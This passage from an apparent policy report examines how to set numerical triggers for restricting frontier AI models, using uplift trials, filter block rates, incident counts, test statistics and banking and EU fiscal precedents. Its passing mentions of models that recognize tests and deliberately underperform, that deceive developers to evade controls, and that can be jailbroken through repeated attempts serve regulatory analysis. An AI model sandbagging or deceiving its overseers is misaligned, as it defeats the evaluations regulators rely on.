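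Koessler and colleagues advise that risk thresholds should inform decisions and not determine them, at least until estimates become more reliable. They suggest first choosing a tolerable level of risk, then working out which model capabilities would push risk above it, and relying mainly on thresholds for those capabilities. Their main reason is that past AI incidents provide little data, so estimates rest on modelling and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know their models and users, and governments, which know more about attackers and vulnerable targets.

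Suppose that a law forbids the release of any model expected to cause more than 0.0001 (10⁻⁴) cyberattacks a year that kill at least 1,000 people. Two competent teams estimate the same chain of events for the same model, and both assume that none of these attacks would happen without it:

| Step | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Groups a year that try such an attack with the model | 1 | 4 |
| Chance that a group gets the help it needs despite the protections | 5% | 20% |
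| Chance that it then carries out the attack | 1% | 2.5% |
| Chance that the attack kills at least 1,000 people | 2% | 5% |
| Expected attacks a year | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |

The teams' estimates differ by at most a factor of four on any step, and it would be hard to prove either team wrong. Yet their final results differ by a factor of 100. Team A puts the risk at a tenth of the limit and Team B at ten times the limit, so whoever chooses the team largely decides whether the developer may release the model.

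A developer that makes its own estimate can get below the limit by being a little optimistic at each step. Halving all four of Team B's figures divides its result by 16, from ten times the limit to about 60% of it. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds create an incentive for low estimates. One of their remedies is to have different assessors estimate each step, which would make it harder for anyone to manipulate the total.

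The law must also define the baseline. Koessler and colleagues prefer to measure the risk a model adds, but say it is unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' models. If it does, each developer can argue that its release adds little because others will release something similar.

### Industries with failure data

Other industries use numerical risk limits. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers measure how often its parts fail and use those rates to calculate the probability for the whole aircraft. If a flight computer fails three times in 100,000 hours, the chance that two independent computers both fail in a given hour is (3 × 10⁻⁵)², or 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is just within the limit.

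That calculation could be wrong, for instance if a single electrical fault disables both computers. But airlines fly tens of millions of hours a year and investigators study the crashes, so a badly mistaken estimate is likely to be discovered. Estimates of AI misuse get much less correction, because attackers, unlike mechanical parts, change their methods when one fails, and developers often replace a model before much evidence about it has accumulated.

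The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶. Between these limits, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This middle band is attractive for AI because an uncertain estimate would lead to more safety work instead of a ban. Under the same limits, however, Team A's model would fall in the middle band and Team B's would still be unacceptable.

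A drafter also cannot simply copy the number from another industry. For the annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit of 10⁻⁶ for transporting dangerous substances and a Swiss limit of 10⁻¹¹ for fixed installations and tunnels, which is 100,000 times stricter.

A risk threshold may be most useful for explaining why legislators chose another threshold. If they record that they set a threshold of 40% on an attack test because they believed it would keep the annual risk below 10⁻⁴, later officials have a reason to change the 40% when the evidence changes.

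### Harm figures in state law

California and New York have put figures for harm into their AI laws. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

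- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York has adopted the same definition. Its amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adds that a fall in share value does not count as a loss of property.

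These figures determine which dangers developers assess and report on. They would not work as an advance trigger because they measure only severity, not likelihood. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will contribute to 60 deaths. That many deaths would exceed the law's threshold, but the law does not specify whether a 1 in 10,000 chance is "material". An agency could avoid the question by waiting until more than 50 people had been killed or injured, but the restriction would then come too late to protect them.

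New York's original frontier AI law prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Even with these thresholds, the outcome of a disputed case would have depended on the meaning of "unreasonable". Lawmakers removed the ban in March 2026.

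The threshold for the number of people has also changed; an earlier version of SB 53 set it at more than 100, according to the California State Assembly. The change makes little difference to a duty to write a safety plan, because the precautions against an attack on 60 people are much the same as those against an attack on 110. The words "single incident" may matter more. If criminals used a model to commit 1,000 separate frauds of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold.

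SB 53's definition contains an exclusion worth borrowing. It leaves out the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't use this exclusion by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answer. This avoids the weakness of an incremental trigger, under which each new model looks harmless compared with the last one.

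### Uplift trials

Researchers can directly measure one step on the path to harm by testing a model's uplift, the difference in performance between people who have the model and people who have only other tools. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the largest trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory.

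In a randomized trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience used either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models, with the models' safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

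The trial had too few successes to give a clear answer. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In an analysis added afterwards, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

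Neither 0.79 nor 1.42 would trigger a law that restricted any model that doubled novices' success. But both results would trigger a law that restricted any model for which the trial could not rule out a doubling, because both intervals reach 2.62. With a baseline of 6.6%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling at the usual level of significance, which is more than four times as many people in total as Hong and colleagues recruited.

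A law that required a statistically significant difference would create the opposite problem, because a developer could avoid the restriction by running a small trial. Suppose a model really doubled novices' success, from 6.6% to 13.2%, and its developer tested it with 20 people in each group. One or two people would typically succeed without the model and two or three with it, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. That result would be weak evidence either way, but under a binding rule it would clear the model.

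The choice of task matters as much as the size of the trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems solvable at a computer, and found that AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4 and the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 4.16, so the result would meet a fourfold trigger only if the law measured odds. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, which may explain much of the gap between the two studies. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

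*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a usable measurement protocol. It specifies who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack to cover and what the comparison group may use. Participants wrote attack plans with or without a model, and experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The Amazon-led study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Because it tested only written plans, this result can't replace a laboratory trial. The framework also requires uplift of "meaningful magnitude", which a law would have to turn into a number.

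Measured uplift also depends on the users. A state laboratory might gain little relative to what it can already do, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that even a modest improvement in such a laboratory could matter more in absolute terms. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for different groups and warns against directly comparing estimates from studies with different designs.

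Trials are also slow. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025, and the results appeared the following February. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* concludes from Anthropic's own capability assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", so the 2025 result offers little reassurance about 2026 models. An agency would do better to use occasional large trials to calibrate a cheaper test. If novices' success doubles only with models that score above 60% on that test, the agency has evidence for setting the threshold at 60%.

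### What "over 99%" measures

A model that can give dangerous help may still be safe to offer if its protections hold. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said that a new classifier, an automated filter, blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. A drafter might want to make such a figure the condition for lifting a restriction.

The 99% figure covers one known bypass technique, not all bypasses, so it is weak evidence about a technique that nobody has tried yet. Anthropic also considered the behaviour that the technique unlocked to be routine defensive work that less capable models could do, so the figure mostly measures how well the filter blocks something Anthropic thought harmless.

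When a test includes both crude and disguised requests, a filter's block rate depends on the mix. If testers send 900 crude harmful requests and 100 skilfully disguised ones, a filter that blocks all the crude ones and 90 of the disguised ones has a block rate of 99%. If half the requests were disguised, the same filter's block rate would be 95%, although it would still miss one disguised request in ten.

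A filter is also more likely to fail against a user who keeps trying. If it blocks each attempt with probability b, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − bⁿ. At a block rate of 99%, this is about 10% after ten attempts, 50% after 69 and 95% after 300. Real attempts are not independent, since the same request may fail every time and a user who learns from each refusal may improve. A developer can make the same filter much more protective by closing accounts after repeated blocked requests, which limits n.

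A filter that refused everything would block 100% of harmful requests, so a block rate must be read alongside a figure for harmless ones. Anthropic says its new classifier flags legitimate coding work more often. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are averages over several categories of harm and could hide poor performance in one of them. They also can't be compared with Anthropic's 99%, which describes a single technique.

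According to Anthropic, the industry has no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. The company is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and proposes four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how much skill and how many retries it needs;
- how easily other people can find it.

The criteria clarify what a block rate leaves out, but the scores can change even when the model doesn't. A bypass becomes easier to find as soon as somebody posts it online, and it adds less to existing tools once a weaker model can provide similar help. A law that used these scores would have to specify the date and the tools for comparison. Anthropic has also revised Fable 5's biology filters since release, so an old block rate may not describe the current version.

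A verbal description of protections cannot replace such a protocol. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new protections and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The government had restricted Fable 5 with the old protections and allowed it back with the new ones, so a developer could not have learned from this description what had to change. A usable condition might give independent testers 500 hours and 50 attempts at each of 100 prohibited tasks, using any technique, and require that they complete no more than one task. The developer could still disagree with the numbers, but it would know what its protections had to withstand.

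### Counting incidents

Incidents are the most direct evidence of harm. California requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, while New York will allow 72 hours when its law takes effect in January 2027. Both laws require developers to warn the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

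The definition is narrow. It covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, but only if somebody is injured or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Otherwise an event counts only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would have to meet this deception condition unless somebody was hurt or the damage exceeded $1 billion, and the condition takes a good deal of judgement to apply. If a trigger is based on reported incidents, the count could therefore stay at zero through events that would worry regulators.

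Some incidents will also go unreported. A developer in California has to report what it discovers, so one that monitors its users poorly will have less to report. If two developers each have ten incidents, and one detects eight while the other detects two, a trigger set at five reported incidents would restrict only the more careful one.

A developer that discovers an incident may have a financial reason not to report it. A company with annual revenue of $500 million would lose about $25 million if a restriction stopped its sales for 18 days, the length of the June order. Cooley puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation in California, and at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York. California's law protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but New York dropped similar protections when it amended its law.

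Outsiders will not be able to check a developer's incident count. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws and plan to publish only anonymized totals, starting in January 2027 and January 2028 respectively. A trigger based on these reports would need a way to confirm an individual developer's figure. Both states accept reports from the public, which should help.

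Incident counts are a poor basis for a first restriction because every unreleased model has a count of zero. Even after release, a clean record is weak evidence that a model is safe when serious harm is rare. A model that causes one serious incident every two years on average has about a 78% chance of causing none in its first six months. Counts also rise with the number of users, so a popular model with good protections could reach the threshold before a little-used model with bad ones.

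Incident triggers are better suited to bringing back a control that an agency has lifted. The agency has already established that the model is dangerous without its protections, and a confirmed incident shows that the protections failed in real use. Investigators then have to determine only whether this model was used in this attack, which they can do quickly. A law could restore the earlier restriction for 30 days after one confirmed attack of a listed kind, and accept evidence from victims and security researchers as well as the developer. Because one incident is enough, the trigger doesn't depend on a complete count. If Commerce had attached such a condition when it lifted the June controls, Anthropic and its customers would have known what could bring the controls back.

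Restricting a model after an incident works only while the developer controls access to it. Reflection AI published Beam's weights, and anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the model. A restriction imposed after an incident could stop further distribution of an open-weight model, but it could not recall existing copies. Restrictions on such models would have to rest on evidence from before release.

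## Setting the number when the measurement is uncertain

A restriction that takes effect before release has to rely mostly on tests, and a test can give a different result each time someone runs it. An unchanged model may complete a simulated attack in three of ten runs today and five of ten tomorrow. A drafter cannot remove this variation, but can decide in advance how often a wrong outcome is acceptable.

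Setting the number requires choosing, in order, the harm to prevent, the rate of mistakes to tolerate, the number of runs, and the cut-off, which is the number of successes at which the restriction applies. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends settling thresholds while designing a test rather than debating them during the evaluation.

### From harm to tolerable mistakes

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) starts from expected harm. For each type of cyberattack, it multiplies the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtracts the damage expected without AI. Under its illustrative inputs, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm. Keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would mean cutting effective access to about 1.5% of its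 level under public release.

The inputs are the authors' own rough estimates, and the trigger they propose, a complete attack on AISI's simulated company network, does not depend on those estimates. The calculation suggests how damaging a missed trigger might be, but it does not produce a cut-off.

For that, the drafter needs two reference points on the test itself. Suppose that lawmakers want to catch any model with a true success rate of 60% on an attack range and leave alone any model with a true rate of 30%. The true rate is the share of runs the model would complete if testers could repeat the test forever. The chance of exactly k successes in n independent runs at a true rate of p is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Adding up the relevant terms gives these error rates for ten runs:

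| Restrict at | False triggers (true rate 30%) | Missed triggers (true rate 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 35% | 5% |
| 5 or more | 15% | 17% |
| 6 or more | 5% | 37% |

Choosing a row means deciding how much worse a missed trigger is than a false one. If 90 of 100 models have a true rate of 30% and the other ten have a true rate of 60%, lowering the cut-off from five to four restricts 18 more harmless models and catches about one more dangerous one. That is worthwhile only if a missed trigger is at least 16 times as bad as a false one. Raising the cut-off to six spares about nine harmless models and misses two more dangerous ones, which is worthwhile only if a missed trigger is less than about five times as bad. Lawmakers who choose five are therefore implicitly treating a missed trigger as about five to 16 times as bad as a false one.

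Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect people to disagree about which mistake to tolerate. They suggest that technically knowledgeable regulators could quickly exempt developers caught by mistake. This would make false triggers less harmful, but it requires letting regulators override the trigger.

Models whose true rates fall between the two reference points remain hard to classify. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, most risks vary continuously, while thresholds draw a sharp line. At a true rate of 45%, a cut-off of five in ten runs restricts the model about half the time, and more runs hardly help. Lawmakers who cannot accept that uncertainty at 45% need to move their reference points.

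### How many runs

More runs reduce both kinds of mistake at once:

| Runs | Restrict at | False triggers (true rate 30%) | Missed triggers (true rate 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 or more | 15% | 17% |
| 20 | 9 or more | 11% | 6% |
| 40 | 18 or more | 3% | 2% |

Confidence intervals also narrow as the number of runs grows. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. Three successes in ten runs give an interval of about 7–65%, and six give 26–88%, so many true rates are compatible with both results. Eighteen successes in 40 runs give a narrower interval of 29–62%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many runs.

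The number of runs needed rises steeply as the models a trigger should catch get closer to the threshold. *KinyaMed* (2026), a paper on testing a medical classifier, calculates how many critical cases a test needs to have at least an 80% chance of showing that the classifier recognizes more than 91% of them. If the classifier really recognizes 97%, 145 cases are enough. At 95% the test needs 365, and at 93% it needs 1,535. On an attack range that allows a model 100 million tokens per run, 1,535 runs could use about 150 billion tokens, so a law that tries to separate 41% from 40% on such a range would be unworkable.

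These calculations assume that the runs are independent. The *KinyaMed* test cases come from a small stock of seed phrases, and cases that share a seed tend to succeed or fail together, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of seeds than to the number of cases. Repeated runs on the same practice network are correlated in a similar way. If testers run a model m times on each network, and r is the correlation between runs on the same network, then n total runs give about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent ones. With r = 0.3, ten runs on each of four networks are equivalent to about 11 independent runs. The measurement protocol should therefore specify the number of different networks as well as the number of runs.

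### Which figure to compare with the threshold

A law that restricts models "at a success rate of 40%" does not yet specify what testers should compare with 40%. Take the result of 18 successes in 40 runs, with a point estimate of 45% and an interval of 29–62%. If the law uses the point estimate, it restricts the model. If it uses the lower bound, it doesn't, because 29% is below the threshold. If it uses the upper bound, it restricts the model, and would do so even after a much better result:

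| Figure compared with 40% | Successes in 40 runs that trigger the restriction | False triggers (true rate 30%) | Missed triggers (true rate 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 10 or more | 80% | Almost none |
| Point estimate | 16 or more | 12% | 0.3% |
| Lower bound | 23 or more | 0.03% | 31% |

This choice determines who has the burden of proof. If the rule uses the lower bound, the agency has to show that the model is above the threshold, whereas if it uses the upper bound, the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold. The point estimate favours neither side, but it ignores how much testing was done, so four successes in ten runs count the same as 400 in 1,000.

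The burden of proof also determines who benefits from a small test. In ten runs, a model must succeed eight times to be restricted under a lower-bound rule, but only once under an upper-bound rule. A developer that controls the number of runs would therefore want very few under the first rule and many under the second. The law should fix the number of runs, or let only the side that bears the burden pay for more, in batches agreed beforehand.

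An upper-bound rule is easy to justify for opening an investigation. The lower bound is better suited to withdrawing a product that customers already depend on, unless the possible harm is so severe that waiting for proof would be reckless.

Anterola and colleagues' cyber trigger applies when the lower bound of the interval exceeds zero. They say this prevents a single noisy run from deciding the outcome, but it cannot do so with the interval they chose. One success in ten runs gives a lower bound of about 0.3%, so the rule restricts any model that succeeds once. As in the invented network attack test, the result then depends largely on the number of attempts. At a true success rate of 5%, going from ten runs to 40 raises the chance of a restriction from 40% to 87%. Anterola and colleagues are right to insist on fixing the number of runs beforehand. But they also list models with no successes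 in ten runs as having a success rate below 5%, although that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 31%.

Their provisional trigger for biological weapons appears to put the burden on the other side. It would compare the 90th percentile of simulated estimates with a chosen increase in an attacker's chance of success, such as a doubling. On this reading, the trigger would be met if just over a tenth of the simulations produced at least a doubling.

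The formula used to calculate the interval can also determine whether a model is restricted. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that the usual error bars, based on a bell curve, are too narrow. After zero successes in ten runs, this method gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the model could never succeed. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, and consider the Clopper–Pearson interval, which produced the figures above, wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also finds that the Wilson interval performs well in small pass-or-fail tests. For six successes in ten, the lower bound is 31% with Wilson and 26% with Clopper–Pearson, so a lower-bound rule with a 30% threshold would restrict the model only if it used Wilson. A drafter can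 avoid this dispute by listing in the law how many successes trigger the restriction for each number of runs, so that an official only has to look up the count.

### A middle band for retesting

Results near the cut-off are the least reliable, so it makes sense to concentrate testing there. A law could require ten runs at first, clear a model with zero to two successes and restrict one with seven or more. A model with three to six successes would get another 30 runs and be restricted if it succeeded in at least 18 of all 40. With the same reference points as before, this gives about 4% false triggers and 3% missed ones. That is nearly as good as always doing 40 runs, but takes only 28 on average.

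The retest must add to the first result, not replace it. A model with a true success rate of 60% has a 17% chance of scoring below a cut-off of five in a single ten-run test. If its developer can take three separate tests and submit the lowest score, the chance rises to 42%. The law must also fix the model's status during the retest, for instance by delaying a new release but leaving an existing product on sale.

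Florida uses a similar sequence for polluted water. Florida DEP's *Aquatic Life-Based Water Quality Criteria Assessment* (2025), a state Department of Environmental Protection rule, puts a river or lake on a "Planning List" when officials can be 80% confident that at least 10% of samples fail a quality criterion. Florida DEP's *Identification of Impaired Surface Waters* converts this test into counts, such as seven or more failures in 40 samples. The list is meant to prompt further study, and officials may not use it in any regulatory program. If there are too few recent samples, Florida DEP collects more until it has at least 20. It then requires 90% confidence before moving the water to the "Verified List", which leads to limits on pollution.

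### Combined triggers

A drafter can also combine two tests. Suppose that each of two attack ranges uses ten runs and a cut-off of five, and that their errors are independent:

| Restriction applies if the model reaches the cut-off on | False triggers | Missed triggers |
|---|---|---|
| One range, the only one used | 15% | 17% |
| Both ranges ("and") | 2% | 30% |
| Either range ("or") | 28% | 3% |

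An "and" condition, which requires high scores on both of two tests, reduces false triggers because both scores would have to be wrong to restrict a safe model. But one mistaken low score is enough to miss a dangerous model. An "or" condition, which requires only one high score, misses fewer dangerous models but produces more false triggers. A law can get some of the benefit of both by using "or" to open an investigation and "and" to impose a restriction.

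The calculation fails when the errors are correlated. A harness that handles long tasks badly will lower the scores on both ranges, and a model that recognizes tests and deliberately underperforms may do so on both. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the "or" rule misses about 10% of dangerous models instead of 3%, and the "and" rule wrongly restricts 9% of harmless ones instead of 2%. If the errors always occur together, the second test adds no information.

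Anterola and colleagues handle dependence between the steps of an attack by estimating each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. A drafter can similarly estimate how many dangerous models a second test would catch among those the first one missed. The second test should catch more of them if it uses a different harness and different testers than if it is another version of the first.

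A condition that every model meets adds nothing to an "and" trigger and makes an "or" trigger restrict every model. Anterola and colleagues recognize this in their biological trigger, which treats expert-level scores on a virology test as a precondition that leading models already meet.

Requiring a result to last is another kind of "and" condition. One proposed trigger for automated AI research applies when a model makes AI progress at least five times as fast as its trend for at least three months. The three-month requirement filters out brief jumps, but in that time AI would advance as far as it normally does in at least 15 months. A fast-moving danger may therefore call for a shorter period, even if that means more false triggers.

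### Keeping the number current

Even a well-chosen threshold can go out of date, and a compute threshold can do so quickly. Suppose a dangerous capability initially takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training and efficiency triples every year, slightly faster than the central estimate given earlier. The table compares the compute needed for that capability with three possible thresholds: one fixed, one scheduled to halve each year, and one set at a tenth of the largest training run, which starts at 10²⁷ FLOP and grows fourfold each year.

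| Year | Needed for the capability | Fixed | Halved yearly | A tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |

After three years, a developer can reach the capability with under 4% of the compute that the fixed threshold allows. The schedule does better, but its threshold is still more than three times too high because its drafter expected efficiency to only double each year. The schedule also helps developers plan their training runs, because they can read every future value in the law.

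The threshold indexed to the frontier moves in the wrong direction and ends up more than 1,700 times too high. Its advantage is the steadier workload described earlier, although even that is uncertain. Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for 2028 is seven to 35 models within a factor of ten of the largest run. They say that the threshold's merits depend partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. They also describe a version that uses the largest run at the start of each quarter as its baseline, so that a competitor's announcement can't change a developer's obligations mid-quarter.

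An index based on capability has a weakness too, because the law would cover fewer systems if progress slowed, even though none had become safer. Brundage and colleagues, for example, define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best on general benchmarks. When progress is slow, last year's best score is only slightly below this year's, so few systems fall between the two.

The remaining option is to let an agency revise the number. The EU lets the Commission change its compute threshold by delegated act, without full parliamentary approval. This is fast enough for AI, but it gives officials considerable power unless the law limits the grounds for a change. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) suggests a workable ground. It proposes to limit training compute and lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given score on broad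 capability tests with less compute than before. If a new model matched the reference score with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, the limit would fall from 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁵. The paper also recommends a substantial safety margin because capability tests are imprecise. A 50% margin would lower the limit further, to 2 × 10²⁵.

This procedure is the best of the four for a compute threshold, provided that the law names the tests and the margin and requires the agency to notify developers of each change. A threshold on an attack test needs less revision, because completing the same attack remains about as dangerous until defences improve. The agency will still have to replace the test when models can recognize it or have trained on it. It should then run the old and new tests on the same models and choose a new cut-off that catches the same models as the old one.

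### A lower value for lifting than for imposing

If the same cut-off both imposes and lifts a restriction, a model near it may go on and off the market by chance. With a cut-off of 18 in 40, a model with a true rate of 45% has a 56% chance of triggering the restriction on each test and a 44% chance of having it lifted on the next. Customers could not rely on the model, and the repeated changes would not improve safety.

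Engineers avoid this problem with hysteresis, which makes the switching point depend on the current state. A thermostat may turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. Likewise, a law could impose a restriction at 18 or more successes in 40 but lift it only at 12 or fewer. The model at 45% would then have about a 4% chance of getting the restriction lifted on a retest, while a model whose developer had reduced its true rate to 20% would have a 96% chance.

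Florida's rules contain a strong version of this. Putting a river on the Verified List with 90% confidence requires seven failures in 40 samples. Florida DEP's *Delisting Procedure* (2025) allows at most one failure in 40 new samples to remove it, which gives 90% confidence that the true failure rate is 10% or less. A river with two to six failures keeps its existing status. Once a river is listed, the burden of proof therefore shifts to showing that it meets the standard. The new samples must also come from seasons and flow conditions similar to those of the original samples, so nobody can clear a river by sampling it only in its best months. A retest of an AI model likewise needs to use the same harness and token budget as the original test.

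Under hysteresis, a model that succeeds 15 times in 40 runs can stay on sale if it has never been restricted, but not if it has. The earlier result justifies some of this difference because it is additional evidence of danger. But the difference also gives a developer a reason to make a small change to a restricted model and release it under a new name, in the hope of facing the cut-off of 18 instead of 12. The cut-off of 12 should therefore apply to any later version built on the same underlying model.

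## Keeping discretion from returning through exceptions, waivers and measurement

Lawmakers tried to constrain officials with numerical rules long before anyone regulated AI. In 1991 the US Congress required regulators to act against banks whose capital fell below set ratios, and in 1992 European governments agreed to keep their budget deficits within 3% of GDP. American regulators mostly acted as required, but banks' ratios often fell too late for the action to help. European governments knew in time which countries had broken the deficit limit but chose not to penalize them.

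### Bank capital and the 2% line

A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. A bank with $100 million in assets and $95 million in debts, mostly to depositors, has $5 million in capital. It can lose that much on bad loans and still repay everyone. If it loses more and fails, a public insurance fund has to cover the insured deposits.

In the 1980s, US regulators often gave troubled banks time to grow out of their problems. GAO's *Bank Supervision*, a 1991 report by Congress's auditors, examined 72 cases and concluded that regulators should have acted more forcefully in 37 of them. It proposed a "tripwire system" that would tie forceful action to specific unsafe practices. Congress responded that year with a system called prompt corrective action, but based it mainly on capital. The statute, U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking § 1831o*, sorts banks into five categories.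 During the financial crisis that began in 2007, they had these thresholds:

| Category | Total capital, risk-weighted | Tier 1 capital, risk-weighted | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Under 8% | Under 4% | Under 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 6% | Under 3% | Under 3% |
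| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

Tier 1 capital is mainly the shareholders' own money, and risk weighting gives safer assets less weight. The leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with total unweighted assets. A bank that falls below the threshold for any one ratio drops a category. Regulators have since raised some of these thresholds.

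An undercapitalized bank may not pay dividends and generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital. Once a bank is critically undercapitalized, its regulator has 90 days to appoint a receiver to take it over and wind it up, or to justify a different action. Congress let regulators set most of the capital ratios but barred them from setting the threshold for critical undercapitalization below 2%.

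Regulators respected the 90-day limit in the crisis. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), by the Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, found that regulators closed 105 of 117 critically undercapitalized banks on time and the other 12 within 129 days, under extensions that the statute allows. Regulators told the inspectors that a "bright line" helped because bank managers and state officials could easily understand it.

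Many banks still failed at great cost. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted 569 banks that fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, all at a cost to the insurance fund. Another 25 banks failed without meeting a trigger. The median loss was 27.7% of assets for failed banks that had met a trigger and 29.1% for those that had not. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the system reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

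Capital falls only when a bank records its losses, and banks tend to record them late. The inspectors reviewed 108 failed banks that had met a trigger and found that 20 had dropped straight from adequate capital or better into the critical category. But more than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, on average for over a year. Although regulators had discretion to act earlier, in many cases they took no enforcement action in that time, or acted only in the last days before a bank failed or met a capital trigger.

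GAO tested some earlier warning signs, including overdue loans, and combined several in a statistical model. The estimated risk of failure within a year averaged about 20% for banks that later failed without meeting a capital trigger, compared with 3% for healthy banks. If these estimates were accurate, about four in five banks with a 20% risk would have survived the year, so an estimate that high is enough to justify opening an investigation but much too uncertain to justify closing a bank.

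The same weakness remained in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed. At the end of 2022 its leverage ratio was almost 8%, above the 5% needed to count as well capitalized. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost market value as interest rates rose, but accounting rules let banks record bonds at cost if they intend to hold them to maturity. Its parent company reported about $16 billion in equity, which left out about $15 billion in losses on such bonds. Subtracting those losses, before tax effects, leaves about $1 billion against roughly $200 billion in assets, or 0.5%, which is below the 2% line.

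Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, and regulators closed the bank the next day. It was still in the well-capitalized category at its last quarterly report. Supervisors had 31 warnings outstanding against the bank and its parent, but none of them required action the way a capital shortfall would have.

### The EU's 3% deficit limit

The EU's treaties set 3% of GDP as the reference value for a government's annual deficit. In 1997 governments added the Stability and Growth Pact, which included a formula for penalties. If d is the deficit as a percentage of GDP, a euro country that failed to correct an excessive deficit would first have to make a deposit, as a percentage of GDP, of

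0.2 + 0.1 × (d − 3)

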